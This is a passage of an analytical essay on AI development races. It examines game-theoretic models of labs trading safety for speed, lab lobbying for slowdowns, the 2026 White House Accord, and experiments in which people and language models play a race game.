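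The numbers in the last row don't show that racing is a mistake. Racing and holding back both bring 3 if the other side holds back, but if it races, racing brings 1 and holding back brings 0. An actor with any doubt that its opponent will hold back therefore does better by racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument also depends on their claims that racing makes an opponent more likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own. If those benefits raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, the game becomes an assurance game. They take no position on what to do about an opponent who is certain to race.

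Their argument is also mainly about countries. A lab that could go bankrupt if it falls a few months behind may have a stronger reason to race than a country does, so line 1 could be true of labs even if it is false of countries.

### Whether the labs want a general slowdown

Another objection is that each lab's interests hardly differ from the group's. A catastrophe would kill the people who run the labs too, and they would share in the cures and wealth if AI goes well. On this view, they move fast because they think the risk is low or the benefits justify it, and they would do much the same without competition.

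But a lab leader who takes their own possible death into account may still ignore everyone else's. They may also consider only the risk their lab adds to the risk from rivals. Suppose each of ten labs accepts one more percentage point of risk to get ahead of the others. The total risk rises by about ten points, while much of the commercial gain cancels out because each lab was trying to gain at the others' expense.

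One test of the objection is whether labs lobby for rules that would slow everyone while they continue to race. They would do this if they wanted everyone to slow down but felt unable to do so alone.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this prediction fairly well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's legislative proposals. Testing rules don't necessarily slow anyone much, but in November he also proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

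OpenAI's record is mixed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed a slowdown and said safety concerns would delay the company's stock-market listing. But Alex Bores, a member of the New York state legislature, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Those efforts don't prove that OpenAI opposes a slowdown, since a lab could oppose state audits and still want a national limit on the speed of AI development. The events of 2026 count against the view that labs don't want general restraint, though the evidence is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

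### Whether a slowdown that suits the labs suits the public

A lab might lobby for a slowdown for reasons unrelated to safety. Doctorow argues that AI companies are trapped in ruinous competition, because customers can easily switch chatbots and every new model soon has a better rival. The companies could escape by agreeing to stop competing, but antitrust law forbids such a pact. He suspects that warnings about superintelligence are a way to get the government's permission for one.

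The labs would then have solved their own collective action problem at the public's expense. Askell and colleagues make the same point about price wars, which are a collective action problem for companies but benefit their customers. Concluding that a pact is good for society because it is good for every lab would be another fallacy of composition.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that the warnings are sincere. AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

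This is good evidence against a plot, but sincere people can still propose rules that favour their own companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race. A rule that keeps every lab in its present position would therefore suit Anthropic.

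A pact on safety differs from a price cartel because customers gain from a price war, whereas people outside the labs bear much of the danger from a race to cut safety. But a single agreement could both reduce that danger and keep prices high. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can agree on a level of safety and still compete on research. A rule that limits dangerous development but lets the labs compete on price and on safer products would benefit the public more. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

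## What models and experiments show about when sensible choices add up to danger

Racing can be the best choice for each lab and still leave every lab worse off, but only under certain conditions. To find those conditions, researchers build models in which every actor correctly pursues its own interest, so any danger comes from the situation rather than from bad reasoning.

### Cutting safety to get ahead

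*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capabilities vary randomly between 0 and µ, so when µ is small, cutting safety can raise a team's score more than skill can. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

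Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

s × e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

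With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it has to win and then avoid a disaster. If both had chosen full safety, each would have expected 0.5. This outcome counts as suboptimality because each team foresees what the other will do. The chance of disaster rises to 80% with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity.

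Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that competition reduces safety. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

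More competitors don't always make a race worse. Polborn (2025) describes a race in which two competitors are enough to create danger and additional ones reduce recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues find a similar effect when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

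### When firms slow down on their own

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety once and cannot react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Their model has four parts:

- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past progress.
- A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a constant rate g, which is below full speed.
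- While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, meaning a rate at which disaster strikes. A hazard of 0.03 a year is roughly a 3% chance each year. The hazard can grow with the distance above the threshold, and it is zero at or below the threshold.
- A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

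With g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, profits grow by α − β, or 10% a year, if both firms race. If both keep to the threshold, they advance at half speed and profits grow by 5% a year. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to growth, which is the lower cutoff. If the hazard is below 0.05, the extra growth outweighs the risk for the firms.

The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α = 0.15. This is the growth a leading firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, because the rival's capability keeps reducing the firm's profits. If the hazard is above this cutoff, the leading firm slows down even if its rival doesn't.

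The table shows what each firm expects to earn, as a multiple of its current yearly profit. It assumes that the firms all start at the threshold, that they discount future profits by 20% a year, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 6.7 | racing only |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 6.7 | racing and pacing |
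| 0.20 | 3.3 | 6.7 | pacing only |

In the first row, joint racing pays both firms more than joint pacing. The firms have no collective action problem, so a pact between them would not slow the race. The conflict is between the firms and everybody else. A hazard of 0.03 gives a 45% chance of disaster over 20 years, but Fudenberg and Koh's firms count only their own lost profits. The race is rational here for the firms as a group, but it does not follow that it is good for society.

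The middle row resembles an assurance game because both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. In the last row, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

However, even when the hazard is high, the leader keeps racing if capabilities are already far above the threshold, because it would lose too much growth and face too much risk while waiting for safety research to catch up. Faster safety research lowers the risk directly and also makes pacing less of a sacrifice. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff in the example falls from 0.05 to 0.02.

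### What rivals can see

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between a firm developing a model and deploying it. The rival learns of the model only at deployment, so the firm can race in secret during the lag and build a lead that the rival cannot undo.

In the example, the firms can tolerate a longer lag when the hazard is higher. With a hazard of 0.10, they can keep pacing if the lag is no longer than about four years. With a hazard of 0.06, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is about eight months. Giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models, the first of Amodei's three steps, would in effect shorten the lag. But it would make no difference if the hazard were below the lower cutoff, because both firms would then rather race.

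Armstrong and colleagues find that information has the opposite effect. In their example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. But those teams choose only once, so they cannot use what they know to respond to a rival that speeds up. AI labs can change course many times, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to them.

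### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous danger would not stop the race. Tan compares a leader, who deploys AGI first, with a follower. AGI is safe with probability π and is then worth V to the leader. Otherwise it does damage D to each player. Deployment costs I. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

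Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, and leading is better whenever πV is greater than I. Suppose π = 0.5, V = 100, I = 10 and D = 200. The leader expects to lose 60 and the follower 100. If D rises to 1,000, the expected losses rise to 460 and 500, so leading is still better by 40.

Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of values of V at which a player deploys AGI despite expecting a loss. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse, running from 20 to 220 when D = 200 and from 20 to 1,020 when D = 1,000.

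Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether a player can reduce the danger by waiting. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate either way, so a player who waits faces the same chance of catastrophe as one who deploys. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses lowers the hazard, because the hazard depends on the most advanced firm. If waiting in Tan's example meant that nobody deployed AGI, a player who waited would get 0 instead of −100, which is better than deploying at an expected loss of 60.

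Tan's assumption fits a lab that is level with a rival certain to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh agree that if the hazard is below their upper cutoff, racing is the best response to a rival that always races. The assumption fits badly if the rival would also pause, or if the rival is far enough behind for the leader to use the time on safety. In Tan's equations, the chance of safe AGI rises with research time, but Tan compares leader and follower at a single moment, so a player who waits never benefits from more research. The result is a version of "if we stop, someone else will build it", and it does not show that a joint pause would be futile.

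Tan also considers players who each believe their own AGI would be safer. If each puts its own chance of success at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, each gains another 0.1 × D by leading. The players who fear a catastrophe most therefore have the most reason to hurry.

### The prize and the hazard externality

Tan proposes holding the player who deploys liable and sharing the prize with the player who doesn't. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much the prize contributes to a race. In the model, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a takeoff period. The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three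 have at stake.

If a common rule delays all three labs by a month, none loses its place, and each loses only 0.25% of the value of its stake, because that value arrives later. A lab that delays alone loses 2.75%, because its chance of winning the prize also falls. And it counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, because the rest falls on its two rivals (the hazard externality). It therefore accepts the delay only if this cuts the total hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25 points is enough.

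| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an input. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. The findings are the differences between that row and the others. The common rule in the fourth row is drastic, since it nearly stops capability research.

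The labs themselves would gain from such a rule. On Gan's figures, each lab's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race, even after allowing for the later arrival. Here the labs have a collective action problem, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's low-hazard case.

Removing the contest alone lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, and removing the hazard externality alone lowers it by 42. These reductions add up to more than the 69 points that a common rule achieves because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard responds three times as strongly to the prize. The contest's share of the gap therefore depends on the order in which Gan removes the two forces. It is 91% if the contest is removed first, 39% if it is removed second, and 65% on average.

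The results are weaker if the danger is smaller. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule lowers that chance to 3.8%, and the contest's average share falls to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, no contest of any strength reproduces the assumed speed, because discounting and the hazard externality alone would make the labs go faster than that. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10%, though those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

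### One lab's restraint and the White House Accord

If one lab in Gan's model alone cuts its research to 0.06%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the common rule achieves. The initial 25% chance of survival is equivalent to three labs each having a 63% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Removing the first lab's risk raises the chance of survival to only 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%. The other two labs also cut their research from 50% to 35%, which accounts for the rest of the rise to 43%.

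How rivals respond to one lab's restraint depends on the prize. If the prize is small compared with what a lab keeps whether it wins or loses, rivals respond to a little restraint by speeding up. In a more optimistic model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down if one firm credibly commits to caution, the University of Chicago reports.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company promises internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It doesn't limit speed either, so each lab in the model gains as much as before by going faster.

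Audits could still make labs put more effort into safety. In Gan's model, if every lab raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. A common rule with the same safety effort would reduce the risk to 4.1%. But Gan does not model the oversight itself, so these figures leave out the chance that an auditor finds a dangerous system and the company stops work on it.

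Open publication would slow the labs as much as a common rule would if every lab shared its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its research, because that research would advance all the labs at once. Real publication falls well short of this because labs publish late and keep some work private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

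### How people play a race game

Real people may not behave as the models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe and moved one step, or chose Unsafe and moved one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the players did not know when it would end.

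The winner received 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects 61 points at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60%, and only 7 at 90%. At 60% and 90%, both players therefore do much better if they both always choose Safe. But even at 90%, a player whose opponent always chooses Safe can win by choosing Unsafe in a single round. That player then has only a 10% chance of a setback and expects about 99 points.

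Participants often chose Unsafe at every level of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that participants would choose Unsafe less often at 90% risk than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. Among participants who were level with their opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, participants who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Both findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

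The experiment provides evidence about the contest for the prize but not about the hazard externality, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group of people who developed the technology alone.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and versions of it with up to five players. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, and the models differed widely in how they responded to opponents. Some recalled the rules well but made mistakes when tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs, so a model's Unsafe choice may not be a strategic decision.
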